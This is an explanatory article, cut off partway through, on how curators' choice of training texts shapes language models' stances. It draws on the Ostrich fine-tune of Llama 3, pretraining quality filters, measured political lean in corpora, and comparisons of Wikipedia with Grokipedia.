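# Source selection in fine-tuning: how chosen authorities shape a language model's stance

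## What it means to train a model on chosen authorities

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training gives it this ability by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to fit text that people wrote. Source selection is the choice of which documents, authors or traditions enter the training set, and in what proportion. The curator is the person, company or state that makes this choice. An authority is a source whose statements the curator treats as reasons to believe or do something. Source selection affects how the finished model answers disputed questions of fact and what it recommends or discourages.

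In June 2024 a developer asked two models whether there is a connection between red meat and heart disease, and published both replies in *Nostr Changes You* (2024). Llama 3, which Meta had released for anyone to download, answered "Yes, but it's complex" and went on to weekly servings, saturated fat and cooking methods. Ostrich answered that there is no scientific evidence that red meat causes heart disease, and that moderate amounts may even be good for the heart. Yet Ostrich is Llama 3, with some further training on texts the developer had chosen. (The post calls Llama 3 the "base model", meaning that Ostrich started from it. A model that answers questions in tidy summaries has almost certainly had fine-tuning from its maker already.)

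The chosen texts were mostly posts from Nostr, a decentralised social network popular with bitcoin enthusiasts. The developer had another language model sort them, threw out news and chatter, and kept posts with "knowledge, wisdom, or even personal opinion that matters". The developer also included some books they considered correct. The training fixed at least one plain mistake, since Llama 3 gave the last word of the acronym Nostr as "Reliably" and Ostrich correctly gave "by Relays". The same training also led Ostrich to claim that saturated fat has no significant effect on cholesterol, which controlled feeding trials contradict. The procedure has no step that could distinguish the correction from the error.

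### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model reads a very large corpus, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next word. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In an explainer on building these systems, Mozilla gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to "What is Mozilla?" with another question, such as "What is Firefox?"

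Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In supervised fine-tuning, these are usually example questions with example answers. Most commercial models then go through preference training, in which people or other models compare several answers to the same question, and the model is trained to make the preferred answers more likely. One common method first trains a separate reward model to predict the raters' rankings. Another, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on the pairs of answers.

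Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by keeping the original weights W₀ fixed and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to them, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. In GPT-3, a square weight matrix can have 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million entries. With a rank of 4 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together have 98,304. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) also stores the fixed weights at low precision, in 4 bits each. It cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, few enough to fit on one professional graphics card.

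LoRA saves computing resources, seemingly with little loss in performance. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it performs the same as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and falls behind only when the data exceed what the added matrices can hold. A few shelves of a curator's favourite books are well within that limit. In *Ostrich 70B*, etemiz describes using QLoRA on six graphics cards to train a later version of Ostrich.

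### Why answers follow the frequencies in the text

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning share one objective, the next-token loss. A token is a word or a piece of one. For a context x (a question, say) followed by the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the higher the loss, and the training software keeps nudging the weights in whatever direction lowers it. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the text is true.

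Suppose now that a question has only two answers, and that a share q of the training texts answers yes. If the model gives yes the probability p, its average loss on the answer is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives p = q, which means the loss is lowest when the model's probability of yes equals the share of yes answers in the training data. If that share is 0.7, the loss is 0.611 for a model that gives yes a probability of 70%, 0.693 for one at 50%, and 0.765 for one at 90%. Overconfidence raises the loss on the no answers by more than it lowers the loss on the yes answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives the general result that minimising this loss minimises the distance between the model's distribution and that of the training data, so the model's probabilities come to reflect frequencies in the data.

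A curator can change a model's answer by changing how often each answer appears in the training data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes selection as a function that assigns each text a whole number, where zero drops the text, one keeps it, and anything higher repeats it. Suppose the answer to a question is yes in 70% of 1,000 texts, and a curator adds 100 chosen texts in which the answer is yes only 5% of the time. If each text counts once, the share of yes falls only to 705 of 1,100, or 64%. If each chosen text counts 20 times, the 100 weigh as much as 2,000, and the share falls to (700 + 100) / 3,000, or about 27%.

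A model that matched this mixture exactly would still lean yes about a quarter of the time if the software picked answers at random according to their probabilities. The developer of Ostrich ran both models at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable next word. At that setting, a model with a 70% or 51% probability of yes always answers yes, and one with a 49% probability never does. Two models can therefore give opposite answers when their probabilities differ by a fairly small amount.

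### Why real models are not simple averages

That arithmetic is an idealisation, and the order of training is enough to make it inaccurate. The developer estimated the first batch of Nostr posts at about 20 megabytes, compared with some 50 terabytes of text used to train Llama 3. If pooled, the posts would make up less than a millionth of the total. They matter because the model trains on them last, when the loss covers only the new texts and the old ones no longer influence the weight updates.

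Whether errors in the training text are consistent with one another also affects what a model learns. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Under the scoring used, frequency matching alone would give the correct solution 50%. In a model of 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 59% against scattered, random errors. It got about 49%, no advantage, against errors that all followed one false rule, though a false rule of a different design did lose some ground. When the false rule supplied four out of five solutions, the model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 90% of pairs. These were small models doing schoolbook mathematics, and results for medicine or politics could differ. Still,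 they give a curator no reason to expect that training will discount a coherent body of text because it is mistaken.

How reliable a source appears can affect how much a model learns from it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) marked made-up definitions with one of two random strings. Definitions marked with the first string always agreed with the rest of the training data, and those marked with the second never did. When the model was later trained on new definitions, it learned more from those marked with the reliable string. The effect was small, and the unreliable definitions also had some influence on the model. In one test, definitions marked with a brand-new string did better than those marked with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

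Preference training rewards answers for scoring well, regardless of how common they were in the data. Xie and colleagues argue that repeated updates can turn even a slight advantage into near-certainty. Preference training does less to change a model's positions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on contested topics and found that supervised fine-tuning set them early. Standard preference data rarely reversed them, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. However, one of the three methods they compared raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 percentage points.

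### Selection when every sentence is true

A curator who selects only accurate reports of real studies on red meat can still influence the model's answer in three ways.

Omission is the bluntest method. Removing 400 of the 700 texts that say yes from the original thousand leaves 300 on each side, which moves the model from 70% yes to an even split without any new writing. Proportion works through repetition and removes nothing, as in the example of the hundred chosen texts. The model card for *Ostrich 27B*, a later model in the same series, makes both complaints about mainstream AI, claiming that the knowledge that matters is "either deliberately omitted or simply outnumbered". That accurately describes how a view can go missing from a model, whatever one thinks of the views in question.

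The way a text frames a view has a subtler effect on what the model learns. Training on "Red meat raises the risk of heart disease" teaches the model to assert the claim, while training on "Some cardiologists say that red meat raises the risk of heart disease" teaches it to put "some cardiologists say" first. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) catalogues similar softening in what models write about a document, where the core claim remains but is weakened by replacing "confirmed" or "proved" with "claims" or "alleges", or by adding a phrase like "according to the document". A curator who rewrites texts before training can soften any authority's claims in the same way, or present one school's opinion as plain fact. Attributing a claim doesn't reliably stop the model from adopting it, though. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that their method also worked with definitions that began "According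 to many texts".

### Fine-tuning, retrieval and system prompts

Even careful attribution rarely survives fine-tuning in usable form. Each text makes small changes to the same weights, and no record remains of which text changed what. Ostrich cannot look up whether its answer on red meat came from a Nostr post, a book or Llama 3's original training. It could name a source if asked, but it would generate that name as likely text, like the rest of its output.

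Retrieval keeps the sources outside the model. For each question, software searches a document store and gives the model the best passages to answer from, leaving its weights unchanged. The system can show the reader the passages, and the curator can correct or withdraw a document without any new training. A system prompt is a simpler method, in which the operator puts an instruction before every conversation. The *AHA Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models by how closely they agree with Ostrich-like ones, gives each model a system prompt saying that it is "a brave bot and not afraid of telling the truth". Anyone who can see such an instruction can judge it, and deleting it removes its effect. Ostrich's training is harder to remove once the developer has merged it into the weights.

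Retrieval isn't neutral either, since somebody chose the document store and models follow what they find there. In an example from *HealthContradict* (2025), a biomedical model and a general one were both uncertain whether coffee can help with weight loss. A correct document raised the probability of the right answer in both models, and an incorrect document raised the probability of the wrong one. Given both documents, both models answered correctly. However, models' answers often leave out the disagreement between sources. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on texts of about 1,000 words that contained two conflicting answers, and for almost every query the models gave one answer without mentioning the other.

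A citation from retrieval gives the reader something to check, which is much more than fine-tuning provides, but it does not prove that the model's answer came from the cited source. On one benchmark in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model credited the supplied passage in 98% of cases where the passage had influenced its answer, and in 65% of cases where it had not.

### Facts, values and value injection

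The question about red meat concerns how things are, and a model's usual answer to such a question is its factual stance. Its normative stance is its usual answer to a question about what is good, right or worth doing. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the difference with "What is the current immigration rate?", which is a factual question, and "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which requires a judgment. Many everyday questions involve both. Whether someone should give up steak depends on the risk of eating it and on how much they mind that risk compared with giving up steak.

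Ostrich's training changed its answers to both kinds of question. When asked whether the bitcoin community's resistance to change is principled or a hindrance, Llama 3 answered that it is both, while Ostrich called it a "principled stance for stability". When asked whether Nostr users may post about conspiracy theories and alternative medicine, Llama 3 advised against it, while Ostrich said they may but warned them to expect criticism.

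That developer was trying to change the model's opinions, but Bhatia and colleagues showed that data nobody assembled for that purpose can cause a similar shift. They fine-tuned the same models on two popular datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks for teaching a model to follow instructions. They then asked the models 550 value-laden questions and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supporting answer by 15 points. The researchers suggest that WildChat probably had this effect because its answers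 came from GPT-3.5, a chatbot known for declining to take sides.

Value injection means shifting a model's normative stance through its training material, whether or not anyone intended the shift. Using the term does not imply that the curator had bad motives. It covers well-intentioned projects such as Ostrich, whose developer, posting as "someone" (2025), hopes to gather "a curator council of wise people" and train a model that cares about humanity. It also applies to WildChat, whose even-handed manner is itself a stance on how to treat a contested question, and to whatever Llama 3 had absorbed about health, bitcoin and free speech before the Ostrich developer downloaded it.

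## Quality filters and the default stance of general models

General models have a stance on red meat, immigration and many other topics before anyone fine-tunes them on chosen books. Their developers rarely pick texts by author or opinion. They start from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, much of which is no use for training. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, give examples such as boilerplate like privacy policies, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. Nobody can read the whole archive, so developers write software to filter the pages, and a general model's default stance comes partly from which pages the software keeps.

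### How developers decide which pages are good

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the best-known early filter, which OpenAI built for GPT-3. OpenAI trained a quality classifier, a small program that scores each page by how much it resembles a set of good examples. The good examples were Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The bad examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish the good examples from average web pages, and it could use any difference between them, whether in accuracy, subject or length.

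OpenAI then kept each page with a probability that rose steeply with its score. For a score s between 0 and 1, the probability was (2 − s)⁻⁹, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, under 3% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. The research group EleutherAI used the same method on the web pages in *The Pile* (2021), an open training corpus, with Reddit-linked pages as the only examples of good text. It replaced the exponent 9 with 3, which kept 24% of pages instead of 6%, because it needed that much text.

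Using Reddit's links as the standard of good writing favors particular news outlets. In an open replica of WebText, Gururangan and colleagues found that the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times were among the top sites, and that 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents. They also cite 2016 figures in which 43% of Reddit users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative.

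Current pipelines are longer, and most companies no longer publish theirs. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters in very general terms and withhold the code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's pipeline in full.

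Some selection happens before any filter runs. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Ai2's statement that it does not collect text from behind paywalls or from sites that explicitly disallow collection. For its web text, the team took 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English. These rules removed 85% of the documents. Deduplication software then deleted exact copies, near copies and repeated passages such as page footers, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

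Two classifiers then sorted the remaining documents. One assigned each document to one of 24 topics, and the other scored its quality. The quality classifier's good examples were instruction data, chatbot conversations (including WildChat, whose answers came from GPT-3.5) and posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. These replaced the encyclopedias and books used in earlier filters, so a web page now scores well if it reads like a helpful explanation. Most of this recipe came from *DataComp-LM* (2024), whose developers tried several sets of good examples, including Wikipedia alone and an approximation of GPT-3's mix. According to *OLMoE* (2024), DataComp-LM's developers built their corpus through experiments that targeted MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and similar benchmarks.

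The last step sets the proportions. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mixture of topics and sources, and measured how much probability each gave to the correct answers on a set of benchmark tasks. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts any mixture's score, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted score. It contained much more science and software than the crawl. Within each topic, pages with higher quality scores appear more often. In one example from the team, the bottom 40% of pages drop out and the top 5% appear seven times.

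Web pages make up 76% of the resulting 5.9 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 14%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%. None of these steps uses selection by conclusion, which means keeping or dropping a source because of what it concludes. They can still affect a model's stance if the pages that score well tend to favor one view.

### Whose writing scores well

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it favoured. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers. School papers work well for this test because they share a genre and each has a known ZIP code, which the researchers matched to census and school records.

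Papers from richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher. The researchers used a regression on 968 of the schools to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The average quality score rose by one percentage point with a 14-point increase in the share of the county's population that is urban, a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, a doubling of home values, or a quadrupling of school size. These effects are modest. Even the gap between an entirely rural county and an entirely urban one is about 7 points, and all the features together account for 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

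An article's subject had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while writing in the first or second person lowered it by 5.

High scores did not indicate reliable text, either. The researchers scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores. A filter of this kind therefore does not screen out falsehoods written in a professional style. It also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below amateur fan fiction.

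Papers in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher, but this raw correlation does not show whether the articles' political content affected their scores. Such counties tend to be urban and educated, and the main regression leaves out vote share.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) applied ten quality and language filters from published models to 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They found similar effects of subject matter. A developer who kept only the top tenth of pages under a classifier trained on Reddit-linked text would keep about 32% of the pages from news and media sites. Removing only the bottom tenth would remove 31% of home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in prestigious occupations scored slightly higher. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the reverse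 because organisations can pay editors.

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, linked the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people, and counted how many mentions of men and women each filter removed. They conclude that filtering affects women most, which holds for the five filters meant to remove harmful content. One list of banned words, for example, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among Western women, these filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors.

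The two quality classifiers had the opposite effect, and a much larger one. The classifier that used Reddit-linked pages as its good examples removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. By the published figures, the word list would lower women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the quality classifier would raise it to 24.7%. The quality classifier was also a poor safety filter, since it kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

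### Left- and right-leaning documents in the training data

None of this measures political opinion directly. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured it in the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose training data do not overlap. They drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out code, mathematics and text not in English. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. If the models chose opposite sides, the researchers used Gemma's label.

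| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

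Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, though about 94% or more are neutral. The fine-tuning and preference data are less political than the pretraining corpora, but their political content is more one-sided.

The labels have sizeable error rates. On 2,923 news articles labelled by people, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, mostly because they labelled left-leaning articles as neutral. They did better on a smaller set of 145 documents from Olmo's training data, finding 89% and 81% respectively. Ceron and colleagues point out that both results suggest the true ratios are higher than the table shows.

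The opposite error, labelling neutral text as political, is harder to rule out. The models labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left- or right-leaning. Their error rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, since they labelled only about 6% of Dolma 3 as political, but even a rate of 1 or 2% would account for a good part of that 6%. The set of 145 documents contains no neutral ones, so it cannot be used to measure this rate. The instructions to the models may also have skewed some labels, because they list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) warns that earlier classifiers of this sort tend to fail on kinds of text they were not built for.

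As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from known news outlets, which they had sorted into 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning ones. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matching documents in the three corpora that record web addresses. This is weaker support than it seems, because left-leaning outlets make up 79% of the list and the researchers counted only documents that their classifier had already placed on the left or right.

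The topics in the fine-tuning data may explain its ratio of 6.29. Several of the common topics have keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "respectful" and "harmful". Developers include many examples in which the assistant declines to repeat a stereotype or recommends treating people with respect, and the instructions to the labelling models listed social justice among progressive positions. The labelling models may therefore have counted some ordinary politeness as left-leaning, though a conservative reader might fairly answer that this kind of politeness is itself political.

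### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Ceron and colleagues compared the data with the models by scoring both on eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state, environmental protection, and law and order. They tested the models with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one on free childcare. They gave each model every statement in 72 wordings, 30 times per wording, and calculated how consistently it agreed or disagreed. A score of 1 means the model always supported a policy, and −1 means it always opposed one.

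To score the data, another language model judged whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. The score is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In the Pile, 1,061 documents support stronger environmental protection and 313 oppose it, which gives a score of 0.54. Human annotators also found these judgments difficult. Two of them agreed well on the environment but much less on budget restraint.

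Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the correlation between data and model scores averaged 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect proportion. Five of the pairings involve Olmo 3 at different stages of training, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and only 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia's result is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers.

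Each of these correlations rests on eight points, one for each policy. In every dataset, the documents on balance support the four policies that the researchers class as left-leaning and oppose the four they class as right-leaning. An imaginary model that scored 1 on the first four and −1 on the rest would have a correlation of 0.90 with the Pile, calculated from the published counts. A correlation of 0.88 therefore shows that data and models lean the same way, but it is not much evidence that a model follows its data issue by issue. There is some sign of this on law and order, which produces weak scores in most of the models and most of the data.

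The pretraining corpora also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, which is too close for a model's correlation with one of them to identify its source. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus, as Olmo 3 does, then it must correlate at 0.77 or more with any other corpus that matches its own at 0.96. Olmo 3 would therefore appear to have been shaped by the Pile, which it never trained on. Ceron and colleagues write that their correlations are associative and not causal. A causal test has to hold the model fixed and change the text, as researchers have done with Wikipedia and its AI-written rival Grokipedia.

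Different teams built the corpora with different filters, yet the corpora lean the same way on all eight issues. Ordinary curation therefore seems to do little to change the direction of a model's default stance, though it may change the strength. The Pile and RefinedWeb differ significantly from Olmo 3's corpora on foreign policy and on free markets. The researchers' counts give a left-to-right ratio of about 2.8 for the main corpus of the previous model, Olmo 2, against 1.77 for Olmo 3. That is a large change between two releases from one laboratory, if the same classifier produced both counts.

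However, every corpus in the comparison had already gone through some selection. Ceron and colleagues call the Pile and RefinedWeb the least curated, but EleutherAI had filtered the Pile's web pages using pages linked from Reddit as the standard. The study doesn't include an unfiltered crawl for comparison, or cover curators who choose texts for the conclusions those texts reach, as the developer of Ostrich did.

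Base models, which have had pretraining but no fine-tuning, already show most of the lean. Olmo 3's scores lean in the same direction at every stage, and the correlation rises only from 0.91 to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. This is compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's positions early if pretraining supplies the direction and fine-tuning teaches the model to state a position consistently. Base models follow instructions poorly and often contradict themselves, so their scores are closer to zero.

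### Bias, fair picture or by-product

People who accept these measurements can still disagree about what the default stance is. Gururangan and colleagues regard it as the result of biased selection. They argue that treating any body of text as high quality expresses a language ideology, a set of mostly unspoken beliefs about whose writing is proper. They also argue that no corpus is truly general-purpose. Their evidence on whose writing scores well is sound, although the effects of place and wealth are small. It does not show that the filter changed the balance of political opinion.

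Another view is that the corpora fairly represent what people publish in English. The news articles that Ceron and colleagues used for testing lend this some support. They come from the 94 most-visited US news outlets, and human annotators labelled 1,148 of them left-leaning and 627 right-leaning, a ratio of 1.83. The ratios for the pretraining corpora range from 1.66 to 2.55. If the most-read American press has about the same balance, the filters need not have added anything. Even then, the corpora would not fairly represent public opinion, because journalists, academics and keen bloggers write a disproportionate share of the web, and people who don't write down their opinions do not appear in it at all.

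The lean could also come from selecting for careful prose. If people who write long, impersonal, well-edited text tend to be on the left, a classifier that favors such text will unintentionally bring in their politics too. The topic and length effects in the school newspapers make this plausible, but two findings count against it as the main explanation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that quality classifiers work because they discard the worst text, not because the remaining pages resemble the good examples, which limits how much of the examples' politics they could carry over. RefinedWeb was filtered with rules and blocklists and no classifier for good prose, yet its ratio of 2.27 is higher than that of Dolma 3, for which Ai2 did use one. The two corpora differ in other ways too, so this comparison is suggestive at best. A direct test would label the same crawl for political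 leaning before and after each filter, much as Stranisci and Hardmeier did with mentions of men and women.

For pretraining, then, published English explains the evidence better than any particular filter does. The fine-tuning data's ratio of 6.29 needs a different explanation because it came from developers' choices rather than from a crawl. Developers wrote, generated or picked those examples to teach a model how to answer, and they could have picked others.

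## The same models trained on Wikipedia or on Grokipedia

Wikipedia and Grokipedia cover many of the same subjects, so a researcher can train one copy of a model on each and see what difference the source makes. Wikipedia is written by volunteers, while Grokipedia is written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk had attacked Wikipedia as an "extension of legacy media propaganda". *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) quotes his goal for Grokipedia as "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth".

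*Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that, according to Musk, xAI told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", using the rest of the public internet. Grok copied Wikipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist but added that her father died in May 2021, citing a ranking of indie rock songs published in 2017, before the reported death.

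Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia within three days of its launch. A notice crediting Wikipedia appeared on 56% of the articles. They converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely it matched the nearest passage in the corresponding Wikipedia article. The average similarity (where 1 means identical) was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% had no notice, compared with 44% of the whole site. Grok seems to have rewritten articles on controversial subjects more freely than others.

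Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides on them, and it now makes most of the suggestions too, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) describe an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March 2026 and a halt to all editing from late April. The site had over 6 million articles by August, and updates resumed in September. DiResta and Robertson also cite a March count of roughly 356,000 citations to Grokipedia across AI systems such as ChatGPT, compared with some 25 million to Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles may also reach future models through pretraining, since a quality filter that selects for resemblance to Wikipedia would probably let them through.

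### How its sources and slant differ

*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles drawn from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited. The pairs fell into two distinct groups, with about 34% near-copies and the other 66% substantially different. In the second group, Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's (8,983 words on average against 6,915), had fewer references per 1,000 words (21 against 35), and were much harder to read.

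To measure political slant, Mohammadi and Yasseri scored the news outlets cited in each article by the politics of the people who share them on social media. The scores hardly changed in the near-copies. In the rewritten articles they moved right on average, though many articles moved left. The shift was largest in religion, history, and literature and art. The outlets that Grokipedia cited most still leaned left overall, so its news sources are further right than Wikipedia's but not right-wing.

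Among the 100 websites each encyclopedia cites most, Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 40 mainstream news outlets and 2 academic sources for Wikipedia, compared with 29 news outlets and 19 academic sources for Grokipedia. They also found that sources Wikipedia's editors rate as generally reliable made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while sources rated generally unreliable made up 2.9% and 5.4%. Wikipedia's own ratings are not a neutral test of a rival, and Triedman does contract work for Wikimedia, though not on this study. But separate ratings by outside experts showed the same pattern. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, a tiny share of its references, while Wikipedia cited neither.

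Two articles can cite the same sources and still favour different sides. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked for this in biographies of American politicians. They used a classifier that estimates from a sentence how likely its author is to support conservatives, and how likely to support liberals. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion ban in 2019. Grokipedia's sentence opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

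In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. So did 53% of 590 Democratic ones, which on average had not moved at all. The figures barely changed after the March rewrite. For 1,022 politicians, Koch and Posztos could compare the shift with a standard score of how each had voted in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The line that best fits the results is

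shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

where a positive shift is to the right. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.30. Politicians more liberal than that tend to get a more liberal biography on Grokipedia, and everyone else gets a more conservative one. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They add that their classifier cannot tell an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's views at length.

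In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) looked beyond the United States and asked four language models, including Grok, to rate the neutrality of articles on 1,394 members of governments. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased, mostly in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia's were slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support gay rights. All four models rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though the difference was small in Grok's ratings. The instructions defined neutrality in terms borrowed from Wikipedia's policy, but removing the definition changed few ratings in a test on 100 pairs of articles. Nobody has yet checked these ratings against human judgments.

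### Five rounds of argument

The two encyclopedias therefore differ in a known direction, though not uniformly. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) used them to test whether the choice of training text changes whose arguments a model accepts.

The method is a simulated debate. The model first gives its view on one of 62 propositions from the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. Another language model then plays a user who tries to persuade it over five rounds. This user has one of five political orientations, from radical left to radical right, and one of three levels of apparent expertise. It argues through emotional appeals, logic or leading questions.

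In the more tightly controlled version of the test, users of every political orientation argue both for and against every proposition, so their orientation determines only the reasons they give. One proposition is that a company's only social responsibility is to deliver a profit to its shareholders. A radical-left user can oppose it because it encourages the exploitation of workers, and a radical-right user because it weakens national industry. If orientation also determined the side users took, a model with progressive views would agree with left-leaning users more often simply because it shared their conclusions.

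A panel of language models classifies each of the model's replies as challenging the user's argument, accepting its general direction with a reservation, accepting it outright, or accepting it and taking it further. Elbouanani and colleagues call the last two "adoption", so a polite reply that concedes a point or two does not count. The panel's decisions on adoption closely matched human labels on a sample of 100 replies, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 93.5 out of 100.

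The main result is the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning users in the probability that the model adopts their arguments. A regression adjusts this gap for expertise, style, the side the user defends and the distance between the user's position and the model's first answer. Before any fine-tuning, the gap across four Qwen and Llama models was 13.6 percentage points in favour of the left. Among users who all defended the conservative side, the models had adopted the arguments of 37% of the left-leaning users and 11% of the radical-right ones by the last round.

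A gap of this kind also appeared when the arguments came from people. Elbouanani and colleagues rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org with a language model in place of one participant, and found an adjusted gap of 7.6 points. Real debaters choose their own topics and arguments, so it is harder to separate a debater's politics from the quality of the case here than in the simulations.

### What happened after fine-tuning

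Elbouanani and colleagues found 52,304 political articles that exist in both encyclopedias. They then fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy of each size on the Wikipedia versions of the articles and another on the Grokipedia versions.

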